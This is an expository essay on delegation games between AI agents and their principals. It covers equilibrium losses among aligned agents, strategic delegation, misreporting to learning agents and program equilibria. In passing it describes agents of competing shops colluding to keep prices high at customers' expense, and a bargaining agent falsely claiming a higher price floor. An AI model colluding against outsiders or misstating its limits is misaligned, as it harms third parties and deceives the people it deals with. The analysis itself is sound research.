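Ana and Ben's agents lost a third of the available value in the prisoner's dilemma, although both served their principals perfectly. The loss can be far larger. Suppose an immediate sale is worth 99 to each side, a lone agent who holds out gets 100 and leaves the other side with 0, and each side gets 1 if both hold out. Holding out is still dominant because it earns 1 more than conceding whatever the other agent does, so both agents hold out and each principal gets 1 instead of 99. Sourbut and colleagues bring the loss as close as they like to the whole range of possible payoffs by changing the numbers, while individual alignment and individual capability stay at 1.

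Agents with similar preferences are not safe from this, as the traveller's dilemma shows. Suppose claims can be any whole number of euros from 1 to 99, with a bonus of €2 for the lower claimant and a deduction of €1 for the higher. The two travellers' payoffs never differ by more than €3, and their collective alignment is about 0.94. Yet in equilibrium both claim €1, when they could have had €99 each.

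People can lose just as much from small mistakes. In the following game, two agents each choose A, B or C. The table gives an agent's payoff for its own choice (the row) against the other agent's choice (the column).

| | Other plays A | Other plays B | Other plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 100 | 1 | 1 |
| **B** | 0 | 0.99 | 0 |
| **C** | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A is the dominant choice for both agents, and if both play it they get 100 each, the best payoff in the table. If both play B, each gets 0.99 and could have had 1 by switching to A, so each has an individual capability of 0.99. Each agent's mistake is small given what the other is doing, but together they lose 99 per cent of the value. Sourbut and colleagues prove that, however small the error allowed to each agent, there is a game that behaves like this. This can't happen with a single agent, because it loses only as much as its own mistake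 takes away.

In some games, every approximate equilibrium lies close to an exact one, so small errors cause only small losses, and Roughgarden's results cover many congestion games. But one bad agent among many good ones can do a lot of harm. Shah and Marden (2026), in *On the Fragility of Efficiency*, studied a learning rule that leads players to the outcome with the highest total payoff, though each player sees only its own actions and payoffs. In one of their three-player games, the highest total is 1.0. When they fixed the third player's action at the one it takes in this best outcome, the total fell to 0.2. With that action fixed, the second player's actions no longer affected the first, so the first learned to benefit itself at the second's expense. Shah and Marden prove that no rule limited to each player's own actions and payoffs can withstand a player whose action is fixed in every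 game, and suggest that robustness may require communication.

These examples have influenced thinking about AI safety. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) cite the delegation game in arguing that capable agents can produce disastrous outcomes even when they are aligned with their principals and have very similar goals, and that safety researchers should therefore work on cooperation too. (Lewis Hammond is an author of both papers.) They concede that better agents can do less to help principals who are badly at odds, but think that real situations in which one side's gain is always the other's loss are fairly rare.

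The experimental evidence is weaker than the theory. Several studies report, in effect, that aligned agents can form a misaligned group. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026), a position paper that uses these studies to argue the same point, acknowledges that none establishes that the agents were perfectly aligned before they interacted. The proofs avoid this problem by assuming perfect alignment, but they show only that the losses are possible, not that they are common.

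### Perfect agents that choose the wrong outcome

Even agents that are fully aligned, capable and cooperative guarantee their principals only a Pareto-optimal outcome, which can be far below the best average if calibration is poor.

Two agents have to choose between X and Y. X is worth 3 to the first agent and 0 to the second, while Y is worth 0 to the first and 4 to the second. Y has the higher total, so they choose it. The first agent's principal has the same preferences as the agent but ten times as much at stake, so that principal loses 30 by not getting X.

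| | Agents' payoffs | Agents' average | Principals' payoffs | Principals' average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 3, 0 | 1.5 | 30, 0 | 15 |
| Y | 0, 4 | 2 | 0, 4 | 2 |

The principals average 2 instead of 15, a loss of 13, even though individual alignment is still 1. With $r^* = 1$, the upper limit on their loss is 13.5, all of it from the calibration remainder.

The proof of Pareto-optimality shows why one can't expect more. Suppose some other outcome were better for one principal and no worse for any other. Aligned agents rank outcomes as their principals do, so that outcome would also be better for one agent and no worse for the rest. The agents' total would be higher, so they would have chosen it. This argument uses only which outcomes each person prefers, not how strongly. When one person must lose for another to gain, as in the choice between X and Y, the comparison depends on how much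 each gains or loses.

If the payoffs are in euros, a side payment could make both principals better off than with Y. For example, the first could pay the second €5 to accept X, which would leave them with €25 and €5. But the agents still weigh the two parties wrongly. Each euro that moves from the first principal to the second lowers the first agent's score by a tenth of a point and raises the second agent's by a whole point. Agents that maximise the sum of their scores would therefore choose X and transfer the entire €30. The principals' average would then be €15, the highest possible, but the person with the most at stake would get nothing.

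Sourbut and colleagues mention that agents' weights could come from explicit instructions or from the rates at which agents exchange one good for another. Neither source is necessarily fair. Someone could also choose the weights deliberately. In the learning rule that Shah and Marden studied, a player can change one parameter of its own algorithm so that the group ends up maximising a total that gives that player's payoff more weight. The other players keep following the rule and see only their own payoffs, so they can't directly detect the change.

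### Experiments with random games

Because a worst-case theorem doesn't show what usually happens, Sourbut and colleagues generated random delegation games with about ten outcomes each. They raised each of the four measures in turn from 0 to 1, holding the other three at 0.9, and created 25 games at each step. The principals' average welfare rose with every measure. Alignment made more difference than capability, which they attributed to the ease of coordinating in small games. Low collective alignment kept welfare down even when the other measures were close to ideal.

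The overall pattern stayed the same in further runs that used games with up to 1,000 outcomes and held the other measures at values from 0 to 1. A separate set of 100,000 simulated games, some with one principal's exchange rate well above the others', confirmed that uneven rates reduced the principals' welfare even when the agents were perfectly aligned and had reached their own highest total.

These results are less impressive than they sound, because no agent played any of the games. For each game, the program listed the outcomes that a given level of capability allows and averaged the principals' welfare over them. Raising collective capability removes the outcomes with the lowest agent welfare, so when the agents are well aligned, the principals' average was almost bound to rise. The comparison between measures is more informative, but it depends on how the games were made. For example,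 the strength of each player's preferences varied only between 0.5 and 1.5. The preferences of someone going to hospital and someone going to the beach differ in strength by much more than that, so miscalibration may matter more in real life than it did in these games.

### Estimating the measures from data

Using the upper limit requires knowing the agents' scores. Sourbut and colleagues tested how well these can be estimated from a sample of outcomes and everyone's payoffs, using 100 random games with up to 10,000 outcomes. Alignment was much easier to estimate than capability, because a sample of outcomes is enough to compare two lists of preferences. Capability depends on what the agents could have done instead, which they may never reveal if they always behave in the same way.

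To estimate capability, Sourbut and colleagues assumed that no payoff is negative and that one can watch the agents acting both alone and together, but they still obtained only upper limits. The limit for collective capability is the lowest average welfare observed when the agents act together, divided by the highest. Suppose that the two cars have a collective capability of 0.5 and we see every average this allows, from 3.5 to 4. The estimated limit is 0.875. If we add 10 to every payoff, which does not change the cars' behaviour, it becomes 0.96. The formula is a ratio, so it has the same weakness that led Sourbut and colleagues to define collective capability by differences.

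Experimenters who can control the agents can learn more by intervening than by only watching. For instance, *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) automated first one half of an exchange between language models and then the other, to separate failures to cooperate from failures of competence. Losses are also harder to measure outside a simulation, because somebody studying two real shopping agents would not have the payoffs for each agent and each principal that the sample contained.

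### Larger games and incomparable people

The upper limits became looser as the random games grew. The misalignment term accounts for at least part of this. Under the Euclidean norm, the strength $\hat m_i$ is the standard deviation of a principal's payoffs multiplied by the square root of the number of outcomes. For two principals whose payoffs have a standard deviation of 1, and whose agents are equally well aligned, the misalignment term is

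$$4\sqrt{N}\,(1 - IA),$$

where $N$ is the number of outcomes. To keep this below 1, the agents need an alignment of 0.92 when there are ten outcomes and 0.992 when there are a thousand. A thousand isn't many. If Ana and Ben's agents have ten possible prices, ten pickup times and ten places to meet, they are already there. The principals' payoffs are no more spread out than before, so their real losses needn't be any larger. I would not expect anyone to calculate a useful guarantee for a real negotiation in this way, though the formula remains a good list of what can go wrong.

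The other difficulty is that the left-hand side of the inequality averages the utilities of different people. Sourbut and colleagues avoid this problem for machines. "Agent welfare" may mean nothing for a program, but one can describe cooperation as reaching Pareto improvements. Each Pareto-optimal outcome maximises some weighted total of the players' utilities, so the outcome the agents reach implies a set of weights, and nobody has to believe those weights are right. This method doesn't work for the principals, because one can't calculate their welfare regret without first choosing a set of weights.

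### Shared agents, teams and outsiders

Not everyone has exactly one agent, although the model assumes they do. One person may employ a whole team. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) found in experiments that teams mostly did worse on safety than a single agent running the same AI model. When a person employs a team, individual alignment has no obvious meaning, because the person's result depends on how the team divides the work.

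Several people may share one agent, as a couple do when they sell a house. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026), a survey, describes a model in which several principals pay one agent's costs. If their interests are close enough, they share the costs, and each does at least as well as if they had controlled the agent alone. If their interests are nearly opposed, they bid against each other, and the winner pays all the costs, overpays the agent and decides what it does. A program has no costs of its own, but the company that supplies it does, so the model could apply to a software agent that takes money from both a shopper and a shop.

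Agents may also delegate tasks to other agents. *Post-AGI Economies* (2026) extends welfare economics to these chains of delegation by recording who gave each agent its task and which person the task is ultimately for. It then compares the agent's objective with that person's welfare. An agent at the end of a chain can follow its instructions perfectly and still score badly if an agent further up passed on the wrong ones.

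The formula leaves out people outside the game. If the agents of two competing shops agree to keep prices high, their collective capability is excellent and the shop owners' welfare regret is low, but the customers pay more. Hammond and colleagues treat such collusion as a separate kind of failure, alongside failed coordination between agents with the same goal and conflict between agents with different goals. One could add the customers as principals, but they would need agents, and a customer who simply pays the listed price has none.

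Finally, the principals in the model do nothing while their agents play. Dube (2026), in *When Is Delegated Play Truthful?*, lets them choose what to tell their agents, each of which turns a report into an action by a fixed rule. Suppose an agent bids 40 per cent of whatever value its principal reports, in an auction where the best bid is half the true value. A principal who values the item at €100 should report €125, so that the agent bids €50. Dube proves that the most a principal can gain by misreporting is the gap between the agent's result after an honest report and its best result after any report. Honesty is therefore optimal only if no other report would lead the agent to a better action.

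Agents that cooperate by maximising a total don't meet this condition. Suppose the first principal's true stakes in the choice between X and Y are 3, and the second principal honestly reports 4. An honest report from the first principal leads the agents to choose Y, which gives that principal 0, while a report of 5 leads them to choose X, which gives 3. The second principal can exaggerate too, and the total would then no longer measure what either person has at stake.

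## Choosing and instructing an agent as a strategic move

A principal who reports a stake of 5 when it is really 3 deliberately gives their own agent the wrong goal. People can also do this openly, by appointing an agent whose goals differ from their own. Economists use the term "strategic delegation" for choosing or instructing an agent in order to change how the other side behaves. The delegation game leaves this out, and misalignment can only raise the upper limit on loss that Sourbut and colleagues prove. But when the other side reacts to the choice of agent, a principal can gain from an agent with low individual alignment.

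In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Thomas Schelling described how bargainers can use agents strategically. One method is to give a representative instructions that the other side can see are hard to change. Another is to hand the matter to somebody with different incentives. For example, an insurance company can threaten to go to court more credibly than the motorist it insures, because it has a reputation to protect in later claims.

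Ana could use the first method in the game of Chicken, where the bicycle goes unsold if both agents hold out. Suppose she orders her agent never to concede, cannot withdraw the order, and makes sure Ben's agent knows this. Ben's agent gets 1 by conceding and 0 by holding out, so it concedes and Ana gets 4. If she could still step in, she would concede rather than lose the sale, so Ben's agent would have a reason to hold out until she did. The order would be useless in the prisoner's dilemma, where Ben's agent holds out whatever Ana's does. If Ben gives the same order at the same moment in Chicken, both get nothing.

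Vickers (1985), in *Delegation and the Theory of the Firm*, applied the idea to companies. A newcomer is considering entering a market that one firm has to itself, and would profit only if that firm did not fight back. Once the newcomer has entered, the firm would earn more by sharing the market than by fighting, so its threat to fight is not credible if it pursues only profit. If the owners leave the decision to managers who care about market share for its own sake, the newcomer has to expect a fight and may stay out. The firm then earns more than it would have under managers who pursued profit.

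### Two firms and their managers

Fershtman and Judd (1987), in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, worked out what happens when both sides can do this. Each of two owners writes a contract for a manager. The managers see each other's contracts, observe the state of the market and decide how much to produce. Each contract rewards a mixture of profit $\pi_i$ and sales revenue $S_i$:

$$\alpha_i \pi_i + (1-\alpha_i) S_i.$$

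If $\alpha_i$ is 1, the manager maximises profit. If it is lower, the manager behaves as though each unit cost only $\alpha_i$ times its actual cost, which has the same effect as a bonus for every unit produced.

Suppose a unit costs €30 to make and the price is €60 minus €1 for each unit the two firms produce. If the firms produce $q_1$ and $q_2$ units, the profit margin on each unit is $30 - q_1 - q_2$ euros. If firm 1's manager maximises profit, he or she responds to $q_2$ by producing $(30 - q_2)/2$ units. If both managers maximise profit, each firm makes 10 units at a margin of €10 and earns €100.

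Now let the first owner pay a bonus of $b$ euros per unit. The manager's best response becomes $(30 + b - q_2)/2$, and the equilibrium moves to

$$q_1 = 10 + \tfrac{2}{3}b, \qquad q_2 = 10 - \tfrac{1}{3}b.$$

The margin falls to $10 - \tfrac{1}{3}b$, so firm 1 earns $(10 + \tfrac{2}{3}b)(10 - \tfrac{1}{3}b)$. The bonus costs the owner nothing, because the owner can lower the manager's fixed salary to match. Firm 1's profit is highest when $b$ is €7.50. Firm 1 then makes 15 units and earns €112.50, while firm 2 cuts back to 7.5 units and earns €56.25. Firm 1 would want to make fewer than 15 units if firm 2's output were fixed, so the extra output is profitable only because it leads firm 2 to make less.

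The second owner can pay a bonus too. In equilibrium, both then pay €6, each firm makes 12 units at a margin of €6, and each earns €72.

| | Firm 2 pays for profit only | Firm 2 pays a bonus for output |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm 1 pays for profit only** | 100, 100 | 56.25, 112.50 |
| **Firm 1 pays a bonus for output** | 112.50, 56.25 | 72, 72 |

*Profits in euros, with firm 1's first. Each owner who pays a bonus sets its size knowing whether the other pays one.*

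Delegation has itself become a prisoner's dilemma. Each owner does better by paying the bonus, whatever the other does, but both earn less than they would if neither could pay one. Their customers gain because they get 24 units instead of 20 and pay less for each.

The incentive weakens in markets with many firms. Fershtman and Judd prove that managers' contracts approach pure profit maximisation as the number of firms grows. With ten firms in this example, the equilibrium bonus would be about €2.70.

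Fershtman and Judd's argument also needs managers with some discretion. If firm 2's owner had ordered its manager to make 10 units, firm 1 would have gained nothing from an aggressive manager, because firm 2's output would not have changed. Fershtman and Judd reply that owners do not want such rigid orders when they write contracts before knowing demand. A manager who can respond to the market can also respond to a rival's contract, and the rival can take advantage of that. The same is true of an AI agent, which people use largely because it can respond to things they did not foresee.

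### When firms compete on price

In the quantity game, a firm cuts output when its rival expands, but in the price game, a firm can usually profit by raising its price when its rival does. An owner who wants the rival to charge more should therefore appoint a less aggressive manager, and Fershtman and Judd show that owners do this by penalising sales.

Suppose two firms sell similar but not identical products. Each sells 33 units, minus 2 for every euro of its own margin and plus 1 for every euro of its rival's. If both managers maximise profit, each firm sells 22 units at a margin of €11 and earns €242. In the equilibrium with delegation, each owner charges the manager €1.50 for every unit sold. The margin rises to €12, sales fall to 21 units, and each firm earns €252, so delegation here helps both firms at their customers' expense. An owner who did this alone would earn about €243, while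 the rival would earn about €251.

Whether people gain from strategic delegation depends on which contracts they can write and on how the other side responds, which they may not know beforehand. Miller and Pazgal (2001), in *The equivalence of price and quantity competition with delegation*, found that if owners have enough power over their managers' incentives, the result is the same whether the managers set prices or quantities. With linear demand and a constant cost per unit, owners have enough power if they can reward each manager for a mixture of their own firm's profit and the rival's.

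### Contracts the other side cannot see

All of these gains come from the other side's reaction, so the other side has to know what it is reacting to. Fershtman and Judd assume that managers know each other's contracts. They defend this assumption by arguing that contracts rarely change, so managers would learn about them over repeated dealings. They add that each owner wants the rival to know its manager's contract.

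When everybody can see the contracts, owners may be able to do much better than €72. Chaim Fershtman, Kenneth Judd and Ehud Kalai showed in *Observable Contracts* (1991) that delegation can then sustain fully cooperative outcomes in equilibrium. In the quantity game, the firms' joint profit is highest when each makes 7.5 units and earns €112.50. Each owner could offer a bonus for reaching a profit of €112.50 and nothing extra for exceeding it, so a manager who has reached the target has no reason to produce more. If the first owner switches to a manager who maximises profit, the second manager can still reach the target by making 15 units, which leaves the first firm with €56.25. The deterrent is a little fragile, since a manager who can't reach the target has no reason to prefer one output to another.

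Michael Katz examined in *Game-Playing Agents* (1991) whether delegation still changes the outcome when the contracts are secret. In the simplest case, where an owner can get a manager to do anything at no extra cost, it doesn't, and the equilibria are the same as without managers. Suppose firm 2 expects firm 1 to make 15 units and therefore makes 7.5. Firm 1's owner would then secretly tell the manager to make only 11.25, which earns about €126.60 instead of €112.50. Firm 2 can foresee this, so it has no reason to cut back to 7.5. Making 10 units each is the only outcome that neither owner would want to change with a secret order.

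Katz also found an exception when managers dislike risk or effort. Owners then have to pay more for some behaviour, which limits what they will want the manager to do even if the contract is secret. A rival can work out that limit without seeing the contract. But a program doesn't need to be paid for effort or risk, so the exception probably matters less when the agent is a machine.

Publishing a contract doesn't help if the parties can change it in private. Firm 1's owner could announce the bonus of €7.50, wait for firm 2 to plan for 7.5 units, and then agree with the manager to make 11.25 units. The owner and manager could share the extra €14. The same temptation exists when both owners have announced bonuses. If its rival makes 12 units, a firm earns €81 by secretly cutting its output to 9 and €72 by keeping its word. A rival who suspects such a side agreement will treat the published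 contract as if it were secret.

### Can a prompt or a system card do the job?

Ana instructs her agent through its prompt, the text that tells a language model what to do. The model's developer may also publish a system card, which describes how the model behaves and how the developer tested it. Either the prompt or the system card would have to meet several conditions to work as Schelling's inflexible instructions do.

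Ben's side has to know about the instruction before acting. A private prompt doesn't meet this condition, because an agent with a limit of €150 can also claim that it may not go below €180. Showing the prompt could backfire, because it may reveal more than the commitment. In *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026), a test of bargaining agents, once an agent discloses its lowest acceptable price, the simulated opponent offers exactly that and refuses to move. (This opponent is deliberately harsher than most, since today's language models often fail to exploit such information.) Ana therefore gains from showing an order to refuse anything below €180, but loses if she shows a note that she would take €150. A system card is public, so Ben's side can know what it says before acting, provided Ben's agent can tell which model it is dealing with.

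Ben's side must also be able to determine from what it sees how Ana's agent will act in this particular deal. The prompt is specific enough, but even if Ana shows it, Ben can't be sure that she hasn't sent her agent another message. A system card is too general. Ben may learn from it that a model tends to bargain hard, but not whether Ana has asked for a quick sale.

Both agents also have to behave as the theory predicts. Ana's agent must obey an order to hold out even when the sale is about to fall through, and Ben's must recognise that conceding is now its best choice. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) notes that people can communicate threats and norms to agents built on language models, but that it is unclear how reliably the agents respond. If Ben's agent ignores the commitment and holds out too, Ana loses the sale because of her order.

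Finally, Ana must be unable to change her mind. Normally she can rewrite the prompt during the talks. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* points out that even if somebody altered the model itself so that it had to hold out, the user could shut the agent down. Ana would want to do this if both agents were holding out, since she could then concede in person and get 1 instead of 0. Agents that serve their principals well make this problem worse. In 30 per cent of the situations in *SovereignNegotiation-Bench*, the principal tightens the price limit partway through, and an agent that closes a deal at the old limit fails. That test makes sense for protecting the principal, but an agent that follows every new instruction can't bind its principal to the old one.

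A system card does better on this last condition, because Ana can't retrain the model. If a model reliably refuses certain offers whatever its users tell it, choosing that model could commit her in a way that her prompt can't. This would work only if she couldn't switch models during the talks and the developer didn't change the model. I think the choice of model is a more promising commitment than the prompt, though a much cruder one, since Ana can't set her own price with it.

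Ben might also learn how Ana's agent behaves by dealing with it repeatedly, as Fershtman and Judd suggested for managers. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) describes evidence that players who always cooperate can stabilise cooperation among more self-interested humans in repeated games. Those humans can respond to consistent behaviour without reading the instructions behind it. Learning this way helps little when the deal is over a single bicycle, but many programs deal with each other thousands of times a day.

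### Misleading one's own learning agent

Advertisers often tell a program what a click is worth to them, and the program then bids for them in repeated auctions. *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) studies users of such programs. Their agents minimise regret, like the learners in Roughgarden's results, which means that over time each does about as well as if it had always made its best fixed choice. The users choose only what to tell their agents at the start. A user may do better by misreporting, even though the agent pursues the goal it is given as well as it can, because a false report changes how the agent plays and the other agents adapt in ways the user may prefer.

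One of Kolumbus and Nisan's examples is the quantity game on a different scale. In the units used here, the true cost is €30 per unit. If one firm tells its agent that the cost is €22.50, the agent overproduces, the rival's agent learns to cut back, and the firm earns €112.50. If both firms understate their costs, each reports €24 in equilibrium and earns €72. The managers' bonuses led to the same results, because understating the cost by €7.50 has the same effect on an agent as a bonus of €7.50.

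But neither firm has seen the other's instructions. Secrecy doesn't undo the effect here the way it does in Katz's single encounter, because each agent reacts only to what the other agent does. Each firm must keep its report in place long enough for the other agent to learn from it. A firm could cheat by switching to a report that makes its agent produce 11.25 units, and earn more until the rival's agent adjusted.

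Misreporting can also help both users or leave their payoffs unchanged. In another of their games, one player has a dominant strategy and gets 2 if both tell the truth. That player can gain by persuading their own agent that the strategy isn't dominant, and when both players misreport, their payoffs approach 3 and 4, better for both than the truthful result. In a variant of matching pennies, a game in which one player wants the two choices to match and the other doesn't, honest users get 1/5 and 1/3. The first can raise their payoff to 1/3 by lying alone, but once both have settled on their best lies, they are back at 1/5 and 1/3. For the quantity game, Kolumbus and Nisan prove that honesty is an equilibrium only if at least one firm would produce nothing under honest reports, or if both have zero costs and so have nothing to understate.

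The companion paper *Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents* (2021) found that the usual advice about honest bidding is reversed when learning agents bid for people. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, and people who bid for themselves can do no better than to bid what the item is worth to them. In a first-price auction, the winner pays their own bid, so people normally gain by bidding less than the item is worth to them. Users of learning agents, however, should tell their agents the truth in first-price auctions and may gain by lying to them in second-price ones.

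Kolumbus and Nisan simulated a long series of second-price auctions between an agent with a reported value of 1 and an agent with a value of 0.5. The first agent soon learned to bid above 0.5 every time. From then on, the second agent lost no matter what it bid, so it never learned to bid its full value. Its bids stayed scattered below 0.5, and the winner paid about 0.27 on average.

A user who values the item at 0.4 can exploit this. If they report 0.4, their agent always loses to the agent with 0.5. If they report 1, their agent nearly always wins at a price of about 0.27, a gain of about 0.13 per auction, and the item goes to the person who values it less. The trick fails in a first-price auction because the losing agent's bids do affect its learning, and that agent ends up bidding close to its full value. The user with 0.4 would then have to pay about 0.5 to win.

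The proof for first-price auctions covers two agents that rarely choose actions that have done badly in the past, and it assumes that their bidding pattern stabilizes. The result for second-price auctions also depends on how the agents learn. Earlier work found that agents do learn to bid their true values if they first bid at random for long enough.

The seller can lose substantial revenue. In a first-price auction for two advertising slots, Kolumbus and Nisan calculate that the auctioneer gets 31 per cent of the total value when users report honestly, but only 11 per cent when they report strategically. *Games with Payments between Learning Agents* (2024) finds that a second-price auction might bring in no revenue if the agents can pay one another.

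### Choosing a speed, a prompt or a provider

A user can also influence the other side by choosing how fast an agent learns. *Delegate Pricing to Algorithms* (Askenazi-Golan, Plumb and colleagues, 2026) models two firms whose pricing programs start by charging mostly high prices and gradually learn to charge a low one. Each firm earns 8 if both charge the high price and loses 1 if both charge the low price. If only one charges the low price, it earns 9 and the other loses 3. The low price is dominant, so one would expect each firm to want the fastest learner.

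A firm gains 1 by undercutting a high-priced rival and 2 by matching a low-priced one, so the sooner firm 1's program cuts its price, the stronger the reason for firm 2's program to do the same. If firm 2's program learns at speed 1, firm 1 does best with a program that learns at about 0.91. Askenazi-Golan and colleagues prove that for some payoffs of this kind, both firms choose slow learners, so customers pay high prices for longer even though the programs are certain to reach the low price in the end. If undercutting a high-priced rival brings the larger gain, each firm always wants a faster learner.

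Unlike these firms, which choose numbers, users of language models choose words. *Reasoning and Behavioral Equilibria in LLM-Nash Games* (2025) treats the prompt as the player's strategy and looks for Nash equilibria between prompts. In rock-paper-scissors, players who choose freely should pick each move a third of the time. In the version in *Game Theory Meets LLM and Agentic AI* (2025), players choose from a limited list of prompts, and the equilibrium doesn't have these equal odds because no prompt on the list makes the model play as the player would like. Choosing a prompt in these games isn't strategic delegation in Schelling's sense, because a player who tries a new prompt takes the other side's prompt as fixed, and the other side's model doesn't react to the change.

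The choice of provider can matter even when nobody knows whose agent they are facing. *Who Is Really Playing?* (Shaki, Hartman and colleagues, 2026) considers AI providers that each instruct many customers and want their combined payoff to be high. If every provider serves only one side of the market, such as only buyers or only sellers, the equilibria are the same as without providers. When a provider serves both sides, its own customers often face each other, which gives it a reason to make them cooperate.

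In one example of a prisoner's dilemma, each player loses 2 if both cooperate and 4 if neither does. If only one cooperates, that player loses 5 and the other loses nothing. One provider has 90 per cent of the customers on each side and the other has 10 per cent. The large provider tells its customers to cooperate and the small one tells its customers not to. The large provider's customers lose 2.3 on average and the small provider's lose only 0.4, because they mostly meet people whose agents cooperate. Anyone choosing between the two would prefer the small provider, though its advantage exists only because most people use the large one. In a game where players win by choosing what the majority chooses, the large provider's customers do better.

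People may also decline to delegate. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) reports an experiment in which participants could choose whether to use a pricing algorithm and whether to keep control over its decisions. Algorithms that encourage collusion when every firm uses them could make the market more competitive when only some participants adopted them and humans kept control. Strategic delegation theory usually assumes that principals delegate whenever it pays, but in this experiment the effect on prices depended on who delegated.

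## Agents that can read or bind one another

An order never to concede is useless in the prisoner's dilemma. Ana would do better with a conditional promise that her agent will concede if the other agent will. Shops make this kind of promise when they advertise that they will match any competitor's price. Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010) note in *A commitment folk theorem* that such promises can make the monopoly price the best choice for every seller, because undercutting no longer wins customers.

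Conditional promises easily become circular. If two shops each promise to charge $50 less than the other, no pair of prices can satisfy both promises. If Ana's and Ben's agents each promise to do whatever the other does, they could keep their promises by both conceding or by both holding out. Kalai and colleagues avoid this circularity by making each side's action depend on the other side's commitment, such as the text of its advertisement or program, rather than on the resulting action.

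### Cooperating with an exact copy

In Tennenholtz's *Program Equilibrium* (2004), each player submits a program to a shared computer, and each program can read the other's text before choosing an action. Suppose that Ana and Ben both submit this program:

> If the other program is identical to this one, concede. Otherwise, hold out.

The computer compares the two texts and finds that they match, so both programs concede and each side gets 3. If Ana submits anything else, Ben's program detects the difference and holds out. Ana then gets 2 if her program holds out and 1 if it concedes, so she can't gain by deviating. The same is true for Ben. The two programs form a program equilibrium, which is a Nash equilibrium among programs that can read one another's code before acting.

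| Ana's program | Ben's matches | Ben's always concedes | Ben's always holds out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches | 3, 3 | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |
| Always concedes | 1, 4 | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Always holds out | 2, 2 | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

*"Matches" is the program above. Ana's payoff comes first in each pair.*

The matching program is never worse for Ana than the other two, whatever Ben submits. But if both sides always hold out, neither gains by switching alone, so the bad outcome is still an equilibrium.

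Tennenholtz's programs contain no loops, so they always finish. A richer programming language would need a rule that programs must finish, or two programs might wait for each other forever. The idea of cooperating with a copy is older than his paper. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) credits it to McAfee, who described such a program in 1984.

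### What conditional commitments can achieve

The same method works in other games if the program contains both a joint plan and a punishment for anyone who submits a different program. Tennenholtz proves that players can reach any outcome that is individually rational, meaning that each gets at least as much as they could secure if the other side did its best to hurt them. In Chicken, Ana can always secure 1 by conceding. Both agents conceding gives each side 3, so it can be a program equilibrium even though it isn't an equilibrium of Chicken itself.

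Kalai and colleagues prove a more general result, the commitment folk theorem. (A folk theorem is a result about how many outcomes can be equilibria.) They show that for any two-player game with a finite number of actions, some set of commitment devices lets the players reach every individually rational payoff in equilibrium, including payoffs that require them to draw lots. Commitment devices can be programs, advertisements or lawyers. A flexible lawyer, for instance, might cooperate with other flexible lawyers and be aggressive towards everyone else.

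Each device must be able to identify the device it meets and must specify a definite action for every device it might meet. The players must also know each other's payoffs. Nobody has to commit, because the set includes devices that play an ordinary action, and the other side's device can't detect which action that will be. With more than two players, the theorem still holds if those who punish a deviator can coordinate their actions.

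Drawing lots helps when only one side can win. Suppose two agents claim the same item. If one fights and the other yields, the fighter gets 10 and the other gets 0. If both fight, each gets 2, and if both yield, each gets 0. Tossing a fair coin to decide who yields would be worth 5 to each, whereas if the agents randomized separately, the most they could get with equal payoffs would be 3⅛ each. But the two sides may not trust each other to toss the coin. In Kalai and colleagues' construction, each side secretly draws a random number between 0 and 1 and puts it in its device. The devices add the numbers and keep only the fractional part. If the result is below ½, the first agent fights and the second yields; otherwise, they do the reverse. As long as one side draws its number fairly, the other can't influence the odds.

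The assumption that everyone knows the payoffs is strong, since Ana doesn't know that Ben would pay €220. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* proves a folk theorem for devices that can also reveal private information under conditions their owners choose.

### Beyond exact matching

The matching program is fragile. If Ben's supplier adds a comment or renames a variable, both agents hold out, even though the two programs would do the same thing. Two companies that develop their agents separately would almost never produce identical text.

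One solution is for each program to look for a proof of what the other will do. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Bárász, Christiano and colleagues (2014) studied programs that concede only if they can prove that the opponent will concede to them. Two such programs can both end up conceding, even though each seems to be waiting for the other. This follows from a theorem of the logician Martin Löb, who proved, roughly, that if one can prove that a proof of some statement would make it true, then one can prove the statement itself. A proof that both programs concede would make them concede, because each concedes when it finds a proof that the other will. Such a proof therefore exists, and both programs find it if they can search for long enough. An opponent that always holds out can't exploit them, because there is no valid proof that it will concede.

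A small change in the rule can ruin this. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) matched the proof-seeking program against one that concedes unless it can prove that the opponent will hold out. Swapping "concede" and "hold out" throughout the first program produces the second. They used this symmetry to prove that the two programs always act in opposite ways. Since the first never concedes to an opponent that holds out, the second must concede and be exploited. They checked their results by computer.

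Proofs about a large neural network may be impossible to find. In *Robust program equilibrium*, Oesterheld (2018) proposed running the other program instead. His program concedes outright with a small probability, say 5 per cent. Otherwise it simulates the other program playing against it and copies the result. If the other program is of the same kind, it may start a simulation of its own, but each program in the chain has a 5 per cent chance of conceding outright, so the chain ends after 20 programs on average. The last one concedes and the others copy it, so both sides concede. An opponent that always holds out gets 4 when Oesterheld's program concedes outright and 2 otherwise, an average of 2.1, when it could have had 3 by conceding. Oesterheld compares his program to tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move.

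This program's choice depends only on what the opponent does, not on how the opponent's code is written. With three players, though, each program has to simulate two others, and the number of simulations can grow without limit. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, prove a folk theorem for simulating programs that share a source of random numbers. They also show that simulating programs without a shared source can't achieve everything that Tennenholtz's programs can.

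To simulate Ana's agent, Ben's agent would have to run it, perhaps many times, which would take a lot of computation. It would also need the instructions given to Ana's agent, which would reveal her lowest price.

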